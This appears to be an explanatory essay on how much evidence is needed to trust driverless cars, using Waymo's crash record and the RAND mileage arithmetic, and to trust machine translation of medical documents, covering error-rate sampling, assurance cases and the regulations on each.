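In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than the average on American roads, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. As with confirming a repair, if a fleet has no deaths in $n$ miles, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about $3/n$. To bring that bound down to 1.09 per 100 million, the fleet needs to drive 275 million miles without a death. In 2016 this looked hopeless, because 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken 12.5 years.

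A fleet that drives so far will probably have some fatal crashes. With $k$ of them, the upper bound becomes $\mu/n$, where $\mu$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^i}{i!}=0.05$$

| Fatal crashes | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million | Upper bound at Waymo's 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million | 1.10 per 100 million |
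| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million | 1.75 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million | 2.32 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 711 million | 2.86 |

Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars appear to have been in two fatal crashes, one in San Francisco in January 2025 and one in Arizona that September. A third, in Dallas in August 2026, is excluded because Waymo's published mileage doesn't yet cover that month or city. Two crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, about a third below the human figure. But the upper bound on that rate is more than twice the human figure, so the data can't rule out that the cars are twice as deadly as human drivers, or that they are much safer.

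Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace it would take about 77 more weeks to reach 578 million miles, and another fatal crash before then would raise the target to 711 million.

The human figure is also only a rough match. It counts deaths, and one crash can kill several people. It includes freeways and motorcycles, and it divides by the miles of every vehicle, although a fatal crash often involves more than one. If fatal crashes involve 1.5 vehicles and kill one person on average, the fair benchmark for a single fleet is about 1.6 per 100 million miles, not 1.09. But Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that new cars like Waymo's do much better than the average car, which is about 12 years old. That argues for a lower benchmark. The benchmark also changes over time, because the American death rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

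Showing that a fleet is *better* than people by a given margin takes longer still. Let $\lambda_0$ be the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the fleet's true rate. For a test with a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, Kalra and Paddock use

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

If the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, showing this would take about 11 billion miles of driving, or about 53 years at Waymo's current pace of 4 million miles a week. If it is 5% safer, showing this would take 215 billion miles.

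The distance needed depends heavily on how much safer the cars are, though those figures are often quoted as if they applied to any driverless car. The formula becomes unreliable when only a handful of deaths are expected, so large improvements need the exact Poisson calculation. If a fleet were truly 80% safer than human drivers, 578 million miles would give about an 87% chance of showing that it was safer. Showing this for injuries takes fewer miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's record can therefore be convincing on injuries even though it is not on deaths.

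### Being in a crash and causing one

The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three fatal crashes, according to the L.A. Times. The San Francisco crash involved an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. In Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing car hit him and drove off (Arizona Daily Star's *Data*). In Dallas, a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

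Anyone who excludes crashes for which Waymo was not to blame also has to exclude from the human rate the deaths of people whose own driving was blameless, which lowers the human benchmark. Excluding only Waymo's would reduce its count to zero and its upper bound to 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the unadjusted human rate.

The less serious crashes provide better evidence about fault because there are more of them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

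| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing touched the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

Most of these crashes look like other people's mistakes, though the descriptions come from Waymo's own reports. Where a Waymo may have contributed, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, 30 metres past an entrance ramp, and four vehicles got round it. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

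That crash would not count in Waymo's comparison with human drivers even if it had happened on a city street. Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records leave out vehicles that nothing touched. This rule is fair, but it misses the harm done when a car causes others to collide without being hit itself. If driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, the omission favours them.

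For a city deciding whether to allow driverless cars, how often they are involved in crashes is a better measure than how often they are at fault, because a car that keeps getting hit does harm no matter who is to blame. Fault matters for deciding what to repair and who should pay.

### Why past miles don't settle the matter

The arithmetic assumes that the whole fleet drives the same way over time and that the roads stay the same. Waymo's fleet has changed a great deal. It drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, and its published rates combine results from every software release.

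Pooling results from different software releases can hide a bad release. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and then a new release doubles the rate. After 20 million more miles, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.60 to 0.64, which nobody would notice. But the new release alone would have 24 injury crashes where 12 were expected, which would be hard to miss. Waymo's fleet drives that distance in five weeks. Waymo pools results because smaller groups give less certain results, which is true for deaths and serious injuries. But the fleet is now large enough for Waymo to report ordinary injury crashes separately for each major release.

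The evidence is also weaker for new places. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only five of its 15 areas and no freeways. A driving record from Phoenix is some evidence about Denver, because much of the skill carries over, but it includes almost no driving in snow.

Another argument is that the RAND calculation demands too much. One safety researcher observes in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that no company would build a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives, so the realistic question is how much the miles driven add to that confidence.

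An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate, and testing before deployment has made us 90% sure it is the lower one. After 100 million miles without a death, we should be nearly 99% sure, although by the RAND method those miles wouldn't show that the car was even as safe as a human driver. If we had started out only 50% sure, we would end at 89%. Good evidence of that earlier kind can therefore replace a lot of driving, but the 90% needs justification, and so far most of it comes from the company that wants to sell the rides.

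### What other tests can add

*Scenario tests* put the car in a defined situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and check what it does. They can cover in an afternoon situations that a fleet might meet once a year. But there are too many possible situations to test them all, since ten features of a scene with five settings each make nearly 10 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every *pair* of settings, but might never combine fog, a flagger and low sun.

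*Simulation* makes it cheap to run millions of scenarios. To turn the results into a crash rate, developers multiply the frequency $p_i$ of each kind of situation by the share $f_i$ that ends in a crash:

$$\lambda=\sum_i p_i f_i$$

If children run out once in 100,000 miles and the simulated car hits one in a thousand of them, this situation adds one crash per 100 million miles to the estimate. If children run out three times as often as assumed, the true rate is three times as high. A situation that nobody thought to include adds nothing, so the estimated total is likely to be too low.

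The simulator also has to model physics and sensors accurately. Developers can check this by recreating real encounters and comparing, for example, when the real and simulated cars began to brake. A simulator that passes this check for dry roads in daylight may still be wrong about how lidar behaves in spray or how wet cones look at night, so the check has to cover the conditions the simulator will be used to test.

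Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the cars would avoid the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause. But the study can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because the original crashes all involved human drivers.

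*Closed-course tests* use the real car with real cones and dummies, which avoids doubts about simulated sensors, but they are slow. If a car handles a layout correctly 59 times out of 59, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than one time in 20. Showing that it fails less than one time in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Staff also tend to build layouts according to the instructions, which real road crews don't always follow.

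In *hazard analysis*, engineers list what could hurt someone, then work backwards to the faults, misreadings or sensible-looking rules that could cause it. This can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but only if somebody thinks of it. Two injuries show how hard such dangers are to foresee. In 2023, after a collision, a Cruise car moved off with a woman trapped underneath. In November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the car ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Clearing the road after a collision and staying put can both seem like sensible rules, but neither is safe unless the car detects where the person is.

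### A short safety case for construction zones

No single kind of evidence is enough, so engineers combine them in a *safety case*: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose Waymo wanted California to let its driverless cars back on the freeways. The part of its case about construction zones might begin with this claim:

> With the current software, on California freeways, the cars enter a closed lane less than once in 10,000 construction zones.

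(The threshold is invented. A real one would need a reason, such as how often human drivers do it and how fast they are going.)

The argument is that a car will enter a closed lane only if it doesn't know about the closure in advance and then either fails to see it or sees it and enters anyway. The case has to cover each of these failures.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
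| The car gets planned closures from the highway agency and routes around them | Comparison of the agency's list with closures that cars found on the road | Emergency works, and crews that start early |
| It recognises cones, signs and patrol cars in time to stop | Detection distances by layout, weather and light, on recordings kept out of training | Layouts missing from the recordings |
| When the cones and the stored map disagree, it follows the cones | Simulation, with a sample repeated on a closed course | A stalled truck ahead that makes the closed lane look like the escape route |
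| It obeys an officer or flagger, and remembers the order when the view is blocked | Closed-course tests with vehicles passing in between | Unusual gestures, or two people giving different orders |
| If unsure, it leaves the freeway or stops without endangering others | Supervised driving and simulation | Places with no shoulder |

The fourth step comes from a real crash on 8 May 2026, when an officer waved a Waymo to a stop at an intersection. Crossing traffic briefly hid the officer, the way looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo filed a recall over this in November 2026, along with a second one for closed freeway lanes. Each covers 4,488 vehicles. The only remedy for the closed lanes so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

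Evidence that each step works doesn't show that the whole system does. By the rule of $3/n$, showing fewer than one incursion in 10,000 zones takes about 30,000 zones in a row without one. Waymo can collect these with people at the wheel, since it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. When a specialist takes over early, as will sometimes happen, Waymo would have to work out what the car was about to do, and it should count doubtful cases as failures.

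Waymo's recall lists 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. To meet the threshold with that record, its cars would have had to pass through about 182,000 construction zones in those 40 days. They may have, but Waymo hasn't published the number. The calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent, but three cars drove into the same closure on 5 November.

A good safety case also states in advance what would defeat it. Here, an incursion at a layout that the tests had marked as safe should be enough to suspend the claim, because it would show that the tests don't predict what happens on the road. Finding that most of the 30,000 zones were long, well-lit closures with a clear row of cones should also be enough. A new software release wouldn't defeat the case, but the company would have to show which evidence still applied to it.

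### Standards for making the case

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Koopman led the drafting of the standard, which is largely a long list of things a developer might forget. It also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements after release that would reveal a false assumption. It doesn't specify how safe the car has to be.

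ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design isn't good enough. Cruise's 2023 crash is a clear example, because nothing had malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers are supposed to make the known hazards acceptably rare and keep searching until few unknown ones are likely to remain. It is hard to tell when few remain, and the RAND arithmetic applies here too.

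ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the learned components, including whether the training data represent the conditions of use, how the developer tested the result, and how the company will notice a decline in performance. A PAS is a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. In the United States, following any of the three is voluntary.

Waymo tests each candidate release against criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and its operations, and aims for what it calls an absence of unreasonable risk. It writes that it uses its crash comparisons to check afterwards whether this process works, not to decide whether a car is safe enough. That division is sensible, but outsiders can see the crash comparisons without being able to fully examine the process, because Waymo has published its approach but not the complete case, with its thresholds and results.

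### What the law requires

| Where | What a company has to show | Who decides before launch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The vehicle meets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags | The company certifies its own vehicle | In force, with compulsory crash reports |
| California | Readiness for each stage, from supervised testing to public service | State Department of Motor Vehicles, with a separate commission for passenger rides | Revised rules since April 2026 |
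| United Kingdom | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Government | Act passed in 2024; the government plans the full scheme for late 2027 |
| United Nations | No unreasonable risk, with a competent and careful driver as the yardstick | Approval authority in each country that applies the rules | Working party approved a draft in January 2026; full vote scheduled for June 2026 |
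| China | Voluntary national standard since 2024; draft of a compulsory one | National ministries and city governments | Draft published in 2026 |

The United States has no federal standard for testing how well software drives. NHTSA acts after cars are on the road, by investigating crashes and pressing for recalls. Companies can therefore start quickly, but the public record of crashes matters more than it does elsewhere. That record lacks most companies' mileage, and Tesla redacts almost everything from its reports, including the description of what happened. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, proposed requiring companies to prepare a safety case.

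California does check before launch, but test mileage provides only limited evidence of safety. Drafts of its new rules required 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. By the same arithmetic as before, 50,000 miles without an injury crash rules out only rates above 60 per million miles, many times the human rate. Each stage is therefore useful for what the company and the state learn from it. Since July, police in California have also been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

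The British test is the most demanding in principle, because it compares driverless cars with careful and competent drivers, who aren't drunk or looking at their phones. The mileage of such drivers is unknown, so a regulator would have to compare behaviour in particular situations rather than crash rates.

A Waymo's collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica shows that "careful" and "competent" are separate demands. If Waymo's account is right, the car braked faster than an attentive person could have, which is competent. But Understanding AI points out that the limit there was 25 mph and a 15 mph school zone was only 40 feet away. A careful driver might well have been going slower than the Waymo's 17 mph.

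Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven over 118 million miles without drivers. Even if they had no fatal crashes, the upper bound on their fatal crash rate would be about 2.5 per 100 million miles. Outsiders can't check how many fatal crashes they have had, because the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

### How safe is safe enough?

One side of this dispute argues that relying on driverless cars more widely would save lives. Jonathan Slotkin, in a New York Times essay that CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) discusses, compares Waymo's record to a clinical trial in which the treatment works so well that researchers stop early and offer it to everybody. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts the cars' rate of serious injuries at about a tenth of the rate for human drivers.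 If that is right, delay also leaves people to be hurt in crashes that driverless cars would have prevented, though nobody can identify who they are.

Waymo estimates that at its present mileage it prevents a crash with serious injury or death every eight days, or more than 40 a year. The estimate assumes that every Waymo mile replaces one driven by a human. If half the miles are driven without passengers and replace no human driving, the figure is still about 20 a year. Waymo also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

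A drug trial is a useful but imperfect comparison. A driverless car's software changes from year to year, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, and by that logic Waymo's record would support adding cars in Phoenix much better than launching in a snowy city. Patients in a trial also agree to take part, but road workers who encounter the cars have not.

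Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue, on the other side, that a better average isn't enough. In their view, the cars also shouldn't shift risk onto particular groups, such as pedestrians or children, and a company should answer for negligent driving by its computer as a person would for her own. A driver who kills someone by running a red light can't use 20 years of safe driving as a defense.

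Suppose 100 people a year die in a city's traffic, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. Driverless cars cut the deaths in vehicles to 20 but raise those on foot to 30. Total deaths have halved, but walking has become 50% more dangerous. On the first view this is a success, while on the second the city has made passengers safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. Waymo's record is very different, with injury crashes involving pedestrians down by 93%. But pedestrians are a broad group, and the figures can't show whether people in wheelchairs or crews on freeways are better off.

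A strict rule that no group may face any new risk would forbid almost everything, and no one could prove that a small group faced none. Airbags are a useful precedent. In the 1990s they saved many lives but killed some children and short adults in crashes that would otherwise have been minor. Regulators kept airbags but had manufacturers redesign them to prevent such deaths.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Whether to let a fleet operate depends mainly on how much total harm there would be with and without it. Whether to tolerate a particular fault depends on how easily the company could avoid it and who bears the risk in the meantime, even if the fleet's average record is good. California's decision in November fits this distinction. The state barred Waymo from freeways, where its cars kept entering closed lanes, but let it keep driving on streets, where its record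 is strong. Nobody can yet estimate how much harm human drivers will do on the freeway trips that Waymo would have taken over.

Koopman also warns that commercial pressure from Waymo's parent company to expand too fast could end as it did at Cruise. Kalra and Paddock proposed rules that change on a schedule as evidence arrives from limited pilots. A freeway service, for example, could be limited to 100 cars until they had driven through 30,000 construction zones without an incursion, then to 500, with an automatic return to 100 if an incursion occurred. Fixing those numbers beforehand would make it harder for the company or the state to change them later because of financial pressure or public anger.

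## What would have to be shown before machine translation is relied on where errors do harm?

Evidence that a translation program is reliable has to match the language pair, the type of text and what the reader will do with the translation. A company can count its evidence for driverless cars in miles because the cars all do roughly the same job, but translation programs are used for thousands of different jobs. A program that is good enough for reading a menu may be far too unreliable for a surgical consent form, so a good general score doesn't settle whether a hospital can use it.

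### From a menu to a consent form

The evidence needed to justify relying on machine translation for a task depends on how much harm a mistranslation could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, and whether anyone would notice the error in time.

| Use | What a wrong reading could cause | Can anyone undo it? | Who might notice? | Reasonable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant menu | A disappointing dinner | Yes | The diner, when the food arrives | None |
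| Appointment reminder | A missed visit | Usually | The clinic, that day | Spot checks of dates and times |
| Discharge instructions | A wrong dose, or a warning sign ignored | Sometimes | Perhaps a pharmacist or a bilingual relative | A measured error rate and a translator's check |
| Asylum statement | Refusal and deportation | On appeal, if someone finds the error | An official, who may blame the applicant | A professional's comparison with the original |
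| Consent to surgery | An operation the patient would have refused | No | Possibly nobody | Professional translation, and an interpreter to answer questions |

The table ranks uses, not documents. For a diner with a peanut allergy, the menu belongs much lower down.

Some companies and researchers already grade uses this way. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, describes a start-up, Opalite Health, that treats routine reminders and educational material as low-risk and sends anything riskier to a human reviewer. Some educational material seems too risky for that category, since a mistranslated leaflet on giving a child insulin can do as much damage as a mistranslated discharge instruction. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* reports a suggestion that software could probably handle routine discharge summaries in Spanish but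 might not suit surgical consent forms in Korean. These examples differ in both language and document type, so they leave open the harder cases of a Spanish consent form and a Korean discharge summary.

### Three thousand documents without a critical error

Suppose a hospital wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 translated document in 1,000 contains a *critical error*, one that could lead a reader to a harmful act or decision. By the rule of $3/n$ used earlier for crashes, its checkers must read about 3,000 randomly chosen documents and find no critical errors. If they find one, they must read about 4,700 documents in total and find no others.

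A good system can easily fail this test. If its true critical error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted limit, it will fail 78% of the time because a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one critical error. Even at 1 in 10,000, it will fail about a quarter of the time.

The result also applies to only one language pair and one type of text. In the Seattle study, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, good results in Spanish didn't carry over to the other languages. A hospital that translates three types of text into 20 languages would need 60 samples, or 180,000 documents in total.

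Haynes gives California prices of roughly $0.10 to $0.30 a word for professional translation. If documents average 400 words and checking costs as much as translating, one sample of 3,000 documents would cost $120,000 to $360,000, and all 60 samples would cost $7 million to $22 million. Checking should cost less than translating, though. Translators in the study by Brewster and colleagues took 7.1 minutes to correct a text, and at that rate one person could check 3,000 documents in about 355 hours, or nine working weeks. Few hospitals could afford 60 such samples alone, but a group could share them.

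A hospital whose translators already correct every draft can collect much of this evidence with little extra work by having them record each critical error. Jaide Health, which supplies translation software to Children's Hospital Los Angeles, has translators sort their edits into style, clarity and critical errors of meaning. According to Haynes, more than 99% of the Spanish discharge summaries there were "medically acceptable". Jaide did that evaluation itself, using feedback from the hospital's interpreters. Even if the figure is right, nearly 1 summary in 100 could be unacceptable, about ten times the limit in this example.

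### When checkers disagree

Checkers miss some errors. If they catch only 70% of the critical ones, finding none in a sample of 3,000 shows only that the critical error rate is below about 1 in 700.

Two people checking the same documents separately can estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose the first finds 10 critical errors and the second finds 8, of which 5 are the same. The second checker found half of the errors the first one found, so her 8 are probably about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 16. Between them they found 13, so about three remain. The true number is probably higher, because an error that one person finds hard to spot is usually hard for the other too.

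Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. In the Boston study, they flagged a normal Spanish term for concussion before accepting it. A hospital therefore needs a written definition of a critical error before the review starts. A translator and a clinician could then settle disputes together, since the translator can judge what the Spanish means and the clinician can judge what a patient might do after reading it.

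### What a model update does to the result

A clean sample is evidence about the version that produced it, used with the same instructions and settings. If the supplier changes the model, the result may no longer hold, and an online service can change without the hospital knowing. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes, or let the hospital stay on one version for a fixed time.

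To retest a new version, the hospital can run it on the same 3,000 documents and have people read only the translations that changed. If 90% were identical, that would leave 300 to read. There may be many more, though, because language models often reword sentences that were already fine. The hospital will also eventually need new test documents, because a supplier that has seen the old ones could tune its system to them.

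Public documents have a similar weakness from the start, because a model may have been trained on them. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026), Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues tested four models on published leaflets about vaccines and cancer. To look for memorisation, they shuffled the sentences and ran the translations again. Scores didn't change significantly in 83% of model-language combinations, but for Claude Opus 4.5 in Tagalog, scores fell by 6%. A hospital can avoid most of this doubt by testing on its own recent, unpublished instructions.

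### What the Stanford researchers propose

In February 2026, Chukwuebuka Anyaegbuna and colleagues at Stanford University argued that medical translation should be validated by whether patients understand the text and can act safely on it, according to Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*. A translation can be accurate and still fail if its vocabulary is too difficult for the patient.

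Their test is *non-inferiority*, which means showing that patients who read the machine version do no worse, within a set margin, than patients who read a certified human translation. Patients would answer questions such as which of several actions is safe after reading their discharge instructions. Let $p$ be the share who answer correctly with either version, and $\delta$ the largest drop that the hospital would accept. For a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system whose true drop is $\delta$, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good, each group needs about

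$$n=2p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $p=0.85$ and a margin of five percentage points, this requires about 630 patients per group. The researchers want stricter limits for life-threatening medication. A margin of one point would require nearly 16,000 patients per group, so a direct search for critical errors is probably more practical for the most dangerous instructions.

They would also require more evidence in some cases than in others. For a well-studied pair such as English to Spanish, a hospital could skip the initial research and concentrate on monitoring. New uses, high-risk uses and languages with little digital text would need a study by an independent body before any patient depended on the system. Researchers would register these studies in a public database like ClinicalTrials.gov, so that nobody could publish only the favourable ones. Small hospitals could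 also use the results without running their own studies.

Testing patients' understanding would catch problems that a count of errors misses, but a non-inferiority test requires only that the machine be about as good as the human translation it is compared with. In Seattle, 20% of the sections that professionals translated into Chinese had clinically impactful errors, so a machine that matched them would still be dangerous. A limit on critical errors should also apply.

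Hardly anyone has run the kind of study the Stanford researchers want. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information* (Elliott, Guitard and colleagues, 2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, found 19 studies of machine-translated health information for patients. One involved members of the public in the evaluation, and none involved patients. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) did use a non-inferiority design to compare an app with certified interpreters on scripted English–Spanish consultations, but bilingual clinicians rated the recordings, and no real patient had to act on what they heard.

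The leaflet study, which shares several authors with the February proposals, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its four models translated 22 leaflets into eight languages and then back into English. The team used LaBSE, another measure based on vectors, to score how close the result was to the original. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954, although in February the Stanford team had singled out Haitian Creole as a language the technology handles poorly.

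Newer models may well have improved in Haitian Creole, but these scores can't establish that they are safe. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 on the same back-translation test, while Claude Opus 4.5's scored 0.987. Either Claude did better than the professionals, or the method favours translations that stay close to the English, because they are easier to translate back. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may miss dangerous errors and that their data can't justify relaxing human review.

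### What the law requires

The main American rule appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the online text of section 92.201 of the federal health regulations. It applies to health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions holds:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
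- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions will nearly always meet at least one of them. The rule was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. Courts have blocked other parts of the 2024 regulations that introduced it, but those rulings concerned gender identity.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) justified its proposed rule by citing research in which every study had found unacceptably high error rates, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. That reasoning no longer fits the best results in Spanish, but it still fits Somali.

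*Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a nonbinding letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, gives the office's interpretation of the rule in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In an emergency, staff may use machine translation first, provided that a qualified translator checks the output as soon as practicable. Where the rule doesn't require a review, staff should warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

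The rule doesn't define "critical", so each hospital has to decide for itself what counts, as the civil rights lawyer Deeana Jang told Haynes. Under eCFR's *Definitions*, a qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages, including any necessary specialised vocabulary, and must follow professional ethics. But the regulations don't set a maximum error rate or require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches, so a translator who skims a page in 30 seconds has arguably met the review requirement.

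Federal policy has meanwhile moved away from language services. President Trump's Executive Order 14224 made English the country's official language in 2025, and Justice Department guidance that July encouraged federal agencies to cut multilingual services they judge non-essential and to consider using machine translation. Neither changes the text of the health rule, though the government may enforce it less.

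The EU AI Act classifies systems by purpose and doesn't treat translation as high-risk in itself. Its high-risk list includes systems that help officials examine asylum claims or help judges interpret facts and law. However, the Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example, on the assumption that such work has very little influence on the later assessment. The case of the Afghan woman whose "I" was translated as "we" shows that this assumption can be wrong, because the court held the discrepancy against her. The Act is in force, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

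NHS England's 2018 guidance on interpreting and translation in primary care advised against automated online services such as Google Translate, because nobody could vouch for their quality. The guidance was written for people who buy language services and was not law. It also predates translation by large language models.

### Two voluntary standards

ISO 18587, published in 2017, covers the full correction of machine output by a human translator, or post-editor. It sets out the qualifications and skills a post-editor needs. Under the standard, the final text should be comparable to a human translation. It doesn't specify which texts are suitable for machine translation, or how a client could verify that an editor catches dangerous errors.

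ISO 5060, published in 2024, gives guidance on evaluating translations by people, machines or both. The method resembles MQM, but the organisation using it chooses the penalties and the pass mark. A hospital could therefore follow ISO 5060 and still pass a long, otherwise excellent translation that contains a fatal dosing error, unless it had decided that a single critical error means failure.

### An assurance case for Spanish discharge instructions

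An *assurance case* is a safety case under a more general name. For an emergency department that wants to use machine drafts in Spanish, it might begin with this claim:

> Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the Spanish discharge instructions our patients receive contain an error that could cause serious injury or death.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies only to the worst errors. In Seattle, 12% of the Spanish documents translated by professionals contained at least one clinically impactful error, so applying the same limit to all such errors would rule out human translators too.

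| Part of the case | What the hospital commits to |
|---|---|
| Scope | Adult instructions from English to Spanish, using one named version of the software; no consent forms |
| Error rate | Two translators read 3,000 machine drafts of past instructions, with separate results for high-risk drugs |
| Human check | A qualified translator compares every draft with the English before the patient gets it |
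| Complaints | Each page carries a number that a Spanish speaker answers, and the patient also gets the English text |
| Monitoring | A second translator rereads 60 randomly chosen instructions a month |
| Withdrawal | Machine drafts stop if a critical error reaches a patient, until the hospital has explained it and retested |

The error rate in what patients receive is the rate in the drafts multiplied by the share of errors that the translator misses. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 drafts contain a critical error (1%), and the translator misses 10 of 200 errors planted in practice batches (5%). The estimated rate is then 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. But both measurements are uncertain. At the unfavourable ends of their 95% ranges, 1.4% of drafts are wrong and the translator misses 9% of the errors, which gives about 1 in 780. The hospital would need better drafts or more evidence before making its claim.

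The calculation also shows that a human check can't make up for a poor draft. If a quarter of the drafts contained critical errors, the translator would have to catch 99.6% of those errors.

The roadmap that contrasted Spanish summaries with Korean consent forms suggests testing a system on old documents in a secure setting first, then in a small pilot, as Slator reports. The pilot is necessary because people behave differently when the work is real. For example, a translator who finds every planted error in a test may miss some when families are waiting.

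The lack of complaints is the weakest evidence that the translations are right, because few patients could spot a wrong dose in a fluent translation, even with the English copy.

Monitoring is slow as well. At 60 documents a month, a year without a critical error shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 240 documents. Reaching 3,000 documents would take more than four years, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. The monthly sample can therefore reveal a sharp decline in quality but can't show that the original claim still holds, so each new version needs to be retested.

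### Will strict rules leave patients with nothing?

The strongest objection to these requirements comes from people who run hospitals. In UC San Diego Health's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, AI leaders from two Californian health systems and co-signatories from many others ask the government to lift the restrictions on machine translation in phases as the tools improve. They write that translators often aren't available immediately, so clinicians put off conversations or use unvetted online tools. Patients also now exchange many short messages with their care teams, and a translator's review can delay each reply or discourage staff from sending one.

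Anyaegbuna and colleagues add that the review rule may limit access most in rarer languages, where qualified translators are scarce. They cite a survey in which 57% of American physicians already used AI translation or planned to within a year, so a strict rule could also increase the unapproved use described earlier.

The reply is to grade the requirements by risk, and the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. The letter proposes phased change and recognises the role of interpreters in face-to-face conversations and of translators for consent forms. The present rule already lets staff send a routine reminder without review if it meets none of the three conditions. The dispute is over cases of intermediate risk, such as a patient's evening message asking whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets.

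The letter's signatories point to evidence that AI tools translate brief messages accurately in some languages. But an error in translating even "No, don't take it" could still harm a patient, and hallucinations in Wu and colleagues' HalloMTBench were most frequent in very short texts. A sensible middle grade might let staff send the translation at once, with a warning and the English text, while a translator checks it within a few hours and phones the patient if it is wrong. That would extend the emergency exception to ordinary care, so it would need a change in the federal position. It would suit advice that a patient can safely reverse the next morning, but not instructions for a first dose of insulin.

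Proper review of Spanish translations may not cause much delay. Interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles used to spend up to two hours translating each patient's discharge papers, and now spend 5 to 10 minutes reviewing a machine draft, according to Haynes. Delay is a stronger objection at Contra Costa Health, also in California, which has 11 full-time interpreters and some patients who speak Khmu or Mayan languages.

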